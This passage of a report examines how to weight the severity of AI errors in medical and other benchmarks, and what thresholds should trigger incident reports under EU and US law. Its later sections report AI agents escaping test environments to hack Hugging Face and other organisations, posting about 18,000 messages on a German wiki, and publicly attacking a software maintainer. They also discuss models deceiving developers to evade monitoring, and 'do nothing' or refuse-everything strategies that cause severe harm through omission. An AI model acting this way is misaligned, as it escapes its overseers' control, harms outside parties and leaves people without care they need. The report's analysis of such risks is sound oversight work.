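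Zrelak and colleagues also varied the disutilities at random by up to 15% in 1,000 simulations, and over 98% of hospitals stayed in the same quarter of the ranking. This suggests that small mistakes in the disutilities don't matter much. But people can disagree by far more than 15%. In the opening example, the severe weight ranges from 4 to 100.

An AI developer could use this method only if it could follow people who acted on its system's advice and compare them with similar people who didn't. Few developers have such records. The method also has the general drawbacks of a single score. AHRQ's *Quality Indicator User Guide* (2024) warns that composite scores can mask important differences between their parts, and describes alternatives such as weighting every part equally.

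### Weights from stable rankings

*First, do NOHARM* presents a medical benchmark of 100 real cases, across ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. For the benchmark's first version, the researchers listed 4,249 actions that someone might plausibly recommend, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians then independently rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9.

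The scale covers errors of omission as well as commission. Appropriate actions are rated 7 to 9, with higher ratings for those that would cause more harm if left out. Inappropriate actions are rated 1 to 3, with lower ratings for those that would do more harm. The middle ratings are for actions of uncertain value. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue treatment. A stronger answer recommended holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, while a weaker one recommended going ahead with the infusion under extra precautions.

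The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise as moderate or lower. Lopez and colleagues did the opposite and kept the more severe of two grades. If each physician independently recognised a truly severe error 90% of the time, all three would do so only 73% of the time. The benchmark would count the other 27% as moderate or lower, so its total of severe errors is probably too low.

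The 2026 version of the benchmark scores each answer with a severity-weighted F1, which combines two measures. Recall (*R*) is the share of the appropriate actions that the answer included, and precision (*P*) falls when the answer includes inappropriate ones. Both use severity weights of 1:8:24, and the score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions. Leaving out the first would do severe harm, leaving out the second moderate harm, and leaving out either of the others mild harm. Their weights are 24, 8, 1 and 1, for a total of 34. An answer that includes everything except the first action has a recall of 10/34, or 29%, although it covers three of the four actions. An answer with only the first action has a recall of 24/34, or 71%. If neither answer recommends anything inappropriate, their F1 scores are 0.45 and 0.83.

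The researchers chose 1:8:24 by trying many sets of weights and checking how much the ranking of models changed between neighbouring sets. They used the lowest weights for which the rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.95. Ignoring ties, this means that about 97.5% of pairs of models were in the same order under neighbouring sets.

This is a sensible precaution against a ranking that depends on a small change in the weights, but it doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. Rankings tend to become more stable as the severe weight rises, because severe errors then determine almost the whole ranking and the exact weight stops mattering. A ranking can therefore be stable because it ignores mild errors. Two systems can also switch places even when the overall ranking is stable. Reducing the severe weight from 24 to 22 would give system A a total of 58 and system B 57, which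 reverses their order.

Another choice is whether to cap the harm counted from a single case. The safety score in the first version of NOHARM capped it at the weight of one severe error. With weights of 1:8:24, three moderate errors in one case would count the same as one severe error, and a second severe error would add nothing. The cap stops one disastrous case from dominating the score, but it also counts an answer with five severe errors the same as an answer with one.

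### Doing nothing can be severely harmful

In the 2026 version, the systems gave advice that could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A "do nothing" strategy, which never recommends a test or treatment, could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. An evaluation that counted only wrong statements would give this strategy a perfect score because it never recommends anything dangerous.

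Some of this pattern comes from the benchmark's design. In the first version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but they also made up 63.9% of the severe errors of a program that chose actions at random. The models' share was therefore only 12.7 percentage points higher than the share produced by chance.

The first version also found that caution improved safety only up to a point. Models that avoided doubtful recommendations tended to be safer than models that recommended almost anything, but the most restrained models were less safe than those in the middle. A prompt that made GPT-5 less restrained improved its safety score, but a similar change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe because it already recommended a lot.

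A language model decides which actions each answer contains. It agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, so it is probably not the weakest part of the method. The absolute rates are less reliable. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the later one. The strategy can't have become more dangerous, so the difference must come from changes to the cases or the scoring. The researchers caution against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics. The percentages are more useful for comparing systems tested on the same version.

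### Weighting the question instead of the mistake

Some evaluations assign a weight to each question. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 fictional patients with fever, modelled on records from Nigerian clinics. The clinic could treat 40 of the patients itself, but should refer 60 to a hospital that day and 100 immediately. A correct answer earns 1, 2 or 4 points, with more points for more urgent cases, and weighted accuracy is the share of the 560 available points that a model earns. Applying this formula to the paper's published counts gives the following results.

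| System | Plain accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 34% |
| Refer everyone immediately | 50% | 71% |

The weights rightly lower the score of Llama 3.1 8B, which got only 23 of the 100 emergencies right. But they also raise the score of a rule that sends every patient to hospital, because it gets all the heavily weighted cases right. Weighting by question also penalizes every wrong answer about an emergency equally. A model loses four points whether it sends a patient with meningitis home or refers the patient later that day.

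A cost table fixes this by setting a separate penalty for each combination of correct answer and given answer. In Gabriel and Olawuyi's "balanced" table, the penalty is 20 for sending an emergency patient home, 8 for delaying the referral until later that day, and 3 for sending someone to hospital immediately when the clinic could have treated them. They also made one table for areas with plenty of hospital capacity and another for areas where hospitals are nearly full, and reported a different winner under each of the three tables.

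Their balanced result doesn't match their table, though. They report that Llama 3.3 70B won with an average cost of 1.86 per patient, but referring everyone immediately would cost only 1.20, since it makes 40 errors at a cost of 3 and 60 at a cost of 2. Their counts also imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost at most 0.90 and Llama 3.3 70B at least 0.91, which reverses the two models' order. Different costs can still produce different winners, as systems A and B show, but these particular winners are doubtful.

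Weights can also make very little difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a test of 150 questions about building rules, with weights of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weights totaled 386, an average of about 2.6 per question. Even if every mistake had been on a life-safety question, the weighted error rate would have been only 17% higher than the unweighted one. It was actually about 4% higher. Evaluators can calculate this maximum before they run a test, and a low maximum is a sign that the weighted score will add little to plain accuracy.

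### Can a single number describe how bad the errors are?

An evaluator can describe how a system's errors are spread across the severity scale instead of choosing weights. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) did this for 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions in eight domains. Other models scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5.

Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, in which small tremors are common and large ones rare:

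log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*.

Here *N* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, *a* reflects how many errors there are overall, and the slope *b* shows how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If *b* is 1, errors of severity 3 or more are a tenth as common as errors of severity 2 or more. If *b* is 0.5, they are about a third as common. A smaller slope should therefore mean a larger share of errors are severe.

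When Wang used human scores, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. With scores from models alone, 31 pairs did. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which were both wrong about 58.6% of the time but had slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. DeepSeek's lower slope makes its errors look more dangerous, but Wang's counts of errors per million questions, which use the model judges' scores, don't support that.

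| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek made fewer errors than Ministral at every cut-off except 3.0, where they tied. The slope is misleading here partly because Wang's method set a different starting point for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers errors from severity 0.5 upwards, while Ministral's covers only those from 2.5 upwards. In a separate test starting at 0.5, Ministral's slope was 0.534, lower than DeepSeek's.

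The counts do support Wang's broader argument that an error rate can hide how severe the errors are. Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar error rates, 59.2% and 60.7%. Yet Llama made about 9,750 errors of severity 3 or higher per million questions, three times Qwen's 3,252.

The scale measures how wrong an answer is, which doesn't always match how harmful it is. An invented book scores 4, the maximum, while the wrong year for a major event scores 2. An invented book could therefore rank above a dosing mistake that kills someone. A hospital or a law firm would need its own scale, based on what happens when someone acts on the answer.

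### Testing the slope

Three experts scored 519 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The reliability of their average score was 0.85, compared with 0.66 for a single expert. Reliability was lower for the model judges, at 0.37 for one judge and 0.55 for the average of two. The experts' and judges' scores still produced similar rankings of the models by slope, with a correlation of 0.89 across 15 models.

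The judges were too harsh, however. Wang had a person check 340 answers that judges had scored as 2, and a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. The counts in the table may therefore include several times as many grave errors as a human would find. The harshness matters less for ranking models if the judges are about equally harsh on all of them.

Wang also tested whether minor errors can predict serious ones, the assumption behind the Heinrich ratio. Wang fitted the slope to each model's errors on easy questions, then used it to predict the number of errors of severity 3 or more on hard questions. The predicted and actual counts correlated at 0.44, well below the target of 0.75 that Wang had set in advance. Only four of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count, and 17 were too low.

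Hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and results on easy questions didn't predict how many more. The average slope was about the same for both (0.92 and 0.96), so the ratio of minor to grave errors didn't shift in a consistent direction. But the difference between the slopes varied from model to model, typically by about 0.2. Over two points of severity, an error of that size in the slope changes the prediction by a factor of 2.5. A developer that tests a chatbot on routine questions could therefore badly underestimate its grave errors on difficult ones.

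The slope also failed two of the three robustness checks that Wang had planned. The first merged the nine scores into fewer levels. To pass, the new ranking of models needed a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original, but the correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Since most severity scales have about five tiers, few organisations could use the slope with the grades they already record. The second check corrected for the judges' harshness and narrowly missed the target, at 0.847. For the third, Wang recalculated each model's slope from random halves of the data, and the estimates typically varied by about 14%, just within the 15% limit.

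Even the direction of one finding depended on the method. Larger models seemed to have a higher proportion of grave errors when the starting point varied by model, but a lower proportion when Wang fixed it at 1.5. Wang's explanation is that the fixed starting point mostly measures ordinary errors, while the variable one concentrates on the worst. That may be right, but a reader who saw only the slope could not tell whether it described mostly ordinary errors or the worst ones.

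### A score, a distribution or a limit

Publishing the number of errors in each tier avoids both the choice of weights and the problems of fitting a slope. Readers can apply their own weights, and nobody has to accept that 24 mild errors equal one severe error. But a table of counts often doesn't produce a winner. For systems A and B, it shows that A makes more errors overall and B makes more of the severe ones, so the hospital still has to choose between them.

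A weighted score can compare any two systems, which makes it useful for tracking many versions of a system or ranking dozens of models. But it also allows a drop in mild errors to offset a rise in severe ones. With weights of 1:8:24 from mild to severe, a developer could report an improvement after a change that added one severe error and removed 25 mild ones. Developers may also tune a system to whatever the score rewards.

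A hard limit on errors in the top tier prevents that trade. If the hospital accepts at most one severe error in its test, system A passes and system B fails, no matter how many mild errors A makes. The hospital can then use weighted scores to compare the systems that pass. This approach suits uses where no amount of convenience would make up for a death.

Limits make the line between "moderate" and "severe" the difference between passing and failing, so a disagreement between two graders can decide the result. NOHARM's unanimity rule would help systems pass, while Lopez and colleagues' rule would make them fail more often. The limit also has to cover omissions, or a system that refuses every question would pass easily, even though NOHARM's results suggest that it would leave many patients worse off.

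The three methods work best together. An evaluator could publish the counts first, say whether each system meets the limit, and then give a weighted score and the weights at which the ranking would change. For A and B, the ranking would change where one severe error is as bad as 15 mild errors plus one moderate error. A hospital manager can judge that comparison much more easily than whether 1:8:24 are the right weights.

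### Rare errors need large tests

Any of these methods can fail if the test is too small to reveal the worst errors. A system that makes a severe error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making none in 100 cases, so it could pass a test that allows no severe errors.

A simple rule shows how much a clean result proves. If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

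(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a severe error | Highest plausible rate | Severe errors per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

None of the three models in IyawoBench sent home any of the 100 emergency patients. An earlier version of the benchmark would have scored all three models as 100% safe, but by this rule each could still send home up to 3% of such patients. The result also depends on what counts as severe. Llama 3.1 8B referred 77 of the 100 for care later that day when they needed it immediately, and Gabriel and Olawuyi warn that such a delay is likely to be fatal in meningitis or severe sepsis.

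The rule assumes that the tests are independent, which is often untrue. The 1,100 items in the full NOHARM test are 100 cases in 11 versions each. A model that gets one version wrong tends to get the others wrong too, and the correlation between versions of the same case is 0.5 to 0.85. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + 10 × the correlation, which leaves the equivalent of about 120 to 180 independent tests. If a model made no severe errors on any of the 1,100 items, its true rate of severe errors could still be around 2%, not the 0.3% that the plain rule gives.

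Comparing two systems takes even more data than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one system makes severe errors twice as often as another, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per system if the rates are 10% and 20%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the number rises to about 23,500.

High severity weights make this problem worse because a few severe errors then determine most of the score. Suppose the errors of systems A and B occur independently and at random. With weights of 1:10:100, the gap between their totals is 75 points, but chance alone would typically move it by about 174 points. With 1:2:4, the gap is 13 points, and chance would typically move it by about 9. The gap is not strong evidence that either system is safer under any of the three sets of weights, so the hospital should first run more tests.

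Evaluators can learn more from a test by choosing cases in which a severe error is possible. For this reason, half of the patients in IyawoBench are emergencies. The overall error rate therefore does not apply to an ordinary clinic, but evaluators can estimate one that does by calculating the rate for each type of patient and weighting each rate by how common those patients are in that clinic.

Another way is to have a model check every answer and have people review only the ones it flags. In a pilot of 100 answers, Wang's model judges flagged every answer that a human had scored as 3 or more, and about 7% of the others. Suppose a test has 10,000 answers, and ten of them have severe errors. If the judges performed as they did in the pilot, people would have to read about 720 answers to find all ten.

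However, Wang's percentages imply that only two answers in the pilot were that severe. A judge that misses half of all severe errors would still catch both of them one time in four. The evaluator could check for missed errors by having people read a sample of the roughly 9,280 answers that the judges didn't flag. But if they read 300 and found nothing severe, by the 3/*n* rule there could still be up to about 90 severe errors among the 9,280.

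## Which AI failures should trigger a report or an escalation?

Even a large test can miss a rare, severe error, so some errors are found only after people start using a system. The developer then has to decide whether to tell anyone. The EU and several US states have set escalation thresholds for when a developer must report a failure to the authorities. Most of these thresholds apply only after harm has happened.

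### Reporting duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and one for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The American laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Start date |
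|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
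| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's most detailed deadlines won't apply for about another year. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, recent amendments to the Act mean that the high-risk rules will apply to sensitive uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

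Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it also requires annual independent audits of large developers, and an auditor might find incidents that a developer failed to report.

Both EU duties cover "serious incidents". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current definition. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

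- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The link can be indirect, so the case of the man who poisoned himself with bromide might count if ChatGPT's advice contributed. A breach of fundamental rights is the only item on the list that doesn't require injury, damage or disruption, so a hiring system that unlawfully screens out women could qualify even if nobody can show what each applicant lost.

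A two-day deadline is hard to apply when it depends on whether the damage is "irreversible." If recovery were as uncertain as it was after the PocketOS deletion, a power company might not know which deadline applied until the shortest one had passed.

SB 53 covers four types of "critical safety incidents", which the table below paraphrases from Sidhu and colleagues' quotations. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

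| Critical safety incident | Does the law require harm? |
|---|---|
| Someone copies, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a model | Yes, a death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it |

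New York's final law uses California's definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Developers of general-purpose models can also sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). It also gives near misses a role that they don't have under the Act. Signatories must reassess their safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*), but they don't have to report those near misses to the AI Office.

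The aims of the Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems include warning authorities early about harmful patterns and holding providers accountable, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). A threshold based on harm suits accountability, since a death or a damaged power station is a clear reason to ask what the provider did. It suits early warning less well, because the first report arrives after harm has occurred.

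### Ten incidents and a flowchart

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of escalation thresholds for AI. They designed a flowchart with eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance and other fields, and applied it to ten incidents.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is that? |
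| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as many do for military AI? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
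| 6. Spread | Does containing it require more than one country? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Did permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries? |

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. A discarded incident could still be a serious matter for one country's police or courts.

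The criteria leave out intent, partly because people can rarely establish it in the first days. Misuse by a fraudster therefore fits the flowchart better than it fits the medication index.

For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the flowchart would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

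| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of users made sexualised images of people with Grok without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
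| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news articles made with AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

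The flowchart worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the spying campaign. It also handled potential harm sensibly in the Moltbook case, where the researchers gained access within three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was only level 2 or 3, but an attacker could have raised it to level 4 or 5, so the near-miss criterion produced an alert.

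The discarded incidents show that the early steps can screen out serious cases. The ricin plot involved a biological toxin, which should make it a strong candidate for immediate escalation. But the question about causation comes first, so if nobody can tell whether AI helped, the case may never be checked against that criterion.

In the school shooting case, AI was a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of the attack. A hospital would probably treat a missed warning as an error of omission, but the flowchart excludes it.

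### Level 3 in every direction

Gomez and colleagues compared the Grok images and the psychological harm with the numerical descriptions on the severity scale. Each reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. The descriptions count casualties or dollars, so they don't fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Like the MIT tracker's scale, this one also has no way to combine a 3 for one kind of harm with a 3 for another.

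Neither case should have passed the severity step under the flowchart's rule, but the paper reports that both did, because treating many small incidents as one cluster raised the total harm to level 4 or 5. The written scale doesn't explain how small incidents add up to a higher level. Someone had to judge that these cases were severe overall, so a different team could follow the same flowchart and reach the opposite result.

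Adding up the levels wouldn't be a good solution, because they are only ordinal. A team could instead include the number of people affected in its descriptions for psychological harm, or adopt an explicit rule that level 3 in three categories is enough to escalate. Either would still require a value judgement, but other people could see and challenge it.

Gomez and colleagues also suggest considering the victim's vulnerability. A chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. Developers already try to detect users' age and signs of mental illness, but incident grades don't reflect this information.

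The test covers only ten cases, and the team that designed the flowchart also judged how well it worked. No second team applied the flowchart independently, so the paper gives no measure of inter-rater reliability. The two Russian disinformation cases share an entry from the AI Incident Database, number 968, so the ten cases aren't fully separate. If all ten results were right and the cases were a random sample, the flowchart could still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

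The cases were also far from a random sample. Most were already notorious, and none was an ordinary failure that clearly needed no escalation. The test can therefore show what a threshold might miss, but not how many false alarms it would produce.

Gomez and colleagues use the results to identify four features that cause current rules to miss incidents. For this part of the argument, they rely mainly on reading the laws as they stood in April 2026 and don't measure how many incidents those laws have missed.

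### Waiting for harm that the developer can't see

Some rules require proof of harm even when the danger is obvious before anyone is hurt. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights to a private server. The developer can tell that the weights were copied but can't see what the thief does with them. Under SB 53, the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it results in a death or an injury, and the developer may never learn of either.

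Gomez and colleagues argue for escalating before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. The theft of a sufficiently capable model's weights could meet all three conditions.

The precedent is an unconditional trigger in the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new form of human influenza to the World Health Organization. One mild case would get a low severity grade, but by the time the number of deaths is alarming, it may be too late to contain the disease.

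An unconditional trigger also means that people don't have to make a difficult judgement under pressure. An official doesn't have to estimate how many people a smallpox case might infect before deciding whether to report it. The drawback is that some reports will turn out not to matter. England's experience with never events suggests that the list should be short and well justified.

Developers' capability thresholds are even earlier triggers. In their safety policies, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe abilities that would make a model more dangerous, for example giving substantial help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a model has reached such a threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards, even if nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't been released.

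A capability threshold responds to a hazard (category A in the medication index), while an incident report responds to something that has gone wrong. A threshold therefore lets a company restrict a model before a terrorist tries to use it. The main weakness is that the developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. A test can also underestimate a model's abilities if the testers don't find the right way to draw them out.

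Incidents can help correct those mistakes. Suppose tests suggest that a model can't break into a well-defended network, and then it does. The break-in may do little damage, but it is strong evidence that the tests were wrong. The EU code's rule about near misses takes such evidence into account by requiring a developer to reconsider its safety framework. A threshold based only on harm would leave that evidence out.

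### Grouping incidents that share a cause

Laws that assess one incident at a time can miss harm that builds up across many. At the peak, Grok users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one such image might be level 2 or 3, so a rule that starts at level 4 would not cover any of them, however many there were. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together.

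As an alternative, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause. One of DORA's criteria for a major incident is more than 100,000 affected clients.

Suppose a faulty coding agent deletes data at 40 small companies with 3,000 customers each, affecting 120,000 customers in total. If a rule like DORA's applied to the agent's developer, the combined incident would pass the 100,000-customer threshold, although no single deletion would.

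Grouping works only if someone can see the separate incidents. The agent's developer might see all 40 deletions, but no single developer would have seen the pattern in the deletions at Replit, PocketOS and the online course platform, because each involved a different product. Connecting them would take a regulator or a shared database. Even shared data from developers might not be enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign, which no AI company's logs would have shown in full.

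The definition of a shared cause also matters. Gomez and colleagues allow technical causes (such as the same software fault), causes related to a model's capabilities, and causes in the surrounding context. If the definition is broad enough, almost any two failures share a cause. "The model gave false information" would group a wrong train time with a fatal drug dose. "The agent had permission to delete live data" is narrower and identifies something a company can fix.

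### Thresholds that people can apply

A legal threshold may also be too vague to use, or so high that it excludes serious cases. The EU's rule on fundamental rights is vague because a developer would have to list the relevant legal obligations, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. "Serious harm" to health is also hard to judge for a company that can't examine the person.

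Where SB 53 uses numbers, it has the opposite problem. Gomez and colleagues give its thresholds as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. They describe a hypothetical data breach that falls below both thresholds even though it affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

The numbers are part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however, so they don't apply to every incident. If a developer loses control of a model and it injures one person, that is enough. There is a gap for the data breach, but it is smaller than it looks from the figures.

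DORA uses lower limits and several measures. Besides the number of clients, they include whether a failure affects more than 10% of users, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches two or more EU countries or costs more than €100,000. A firm can check most of these in its own records within a day or two, which makes them easier to apply than "serious harm", but they mainly capture harm that is easy to count. A chatbot that encouraged one person's suicide might not meet any of them, so a version for AI would need a separate trigger for deaths.

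### Harm that never starts or stops

The last gap concerns harm that continues at a low level across a large population, which Gomez and colleagues call a "standing condition". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Developers have no obvious moment to report this kind of harm. If its presence alone triggered a report, they would be reporting constantly, but if they waited for a distinct incident, they might ignore the problem altogether.

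Many of the 500,000 people would have been ill anyway, and a chatbot may have helped some of them, so we also can't use a single week's total to count the people ChatGPT harmed.

Organizations could set a tolerance for AI failures and escalate when failures exceed it. Banks expect some fraud every month, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set limit. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

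Suppose the tolerance for ChatGPT were a 10% rise above the baseline. An increase from 0.07% to 0.077% of weekly users, or about 50,000 more people each week, would then trigger a report. With so many users, random variation would hardly affect the figure, so a rise of that size would need an explanation. The cause might be a change to the model, a change in who uses it, or a new version of the software that detects the warning signs.

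A steady rate would never trigger this kind of alarm, even if it was far too high from the start. A regulator could add a fixed ceiling to catch such rates. Gomez and colleagues likewise propose reports when the rate jumps, when it rises steadily over a set period, or when a particular harm crosses a limit.

AI companies aren't ready for this yet. OpenAI measures signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million Claude conversations. It found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 and an increase between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures only partly overlap, and both come from occasional studies. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on definitions, then measuring continuously, and only then setting tolerances. Otherwise each developer will choose its own baseline.

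### Agents that left their test environments

Several incidents in 2026 test harm-based thresholds. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

Two other cases involved OpenAI's agents. *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the agents left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Independent security researchers say that in May agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack.

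The table compares these events with three thresholds. The judgements are tentative because many of the facts aren't public. The last column uses Gomez and colleagues' proposed immediate trigger for loss of control.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Loss of control, whether or not there was harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unclear | Probably not, with no known injuries | Yes |
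| Claude and three organisations | Unclear | Probably not, with no known injuries | Yes |
| German wiki | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| RubyGems | Unclear | Probably not | Depends on the disputed facts |

Neither harm-based threshold clearly covers any of the four. In the EU, a hack might count as serious harm to property, but the law doesn't specify how much harm is enough. Hennis finds the wiki even harder to fit into the definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. SB 53's deception rule might apply if a model had misled its developer to escape, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

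OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, but a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed that the company filed no formal report on RubyGems. The article suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Euractiv states that it didn't, but The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the Commission had received an incident report from the company. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face. This uncertainty shows how little outsiders can learn about whether the reporting rules work.

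The Commission has sought information beyond incident reports. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes formal requests for information that the AI Office reportedly sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

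The inquiries may depend on whether the AI Act covers escapes during testing, a question unrelated to severity. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover these escapes. But the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that hacks another company has certainly acted in the real world, although nobody planned the hack as a real-world test.

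The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the Commission accepts the lawyers' reading instead, changing the severity threshold won't help, because an agent could do severe damage during a test and still fall outside the Act's reporting duty.

An unconditional trigger for loss of control would have made the hacks much easier to classify. The wiki is harder to classify because it doesn't clearly meet the three conditions Gomez and colleagues give for escalation before harm. Messages on a dormant website were never likely to cause severe, irreversible damage. But the episode showed that large numbers of agents could act in ways their developer hadn't intended, and a regulator might reasonably want to know that before a similar case involves a bank.

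### Too many reports or too few

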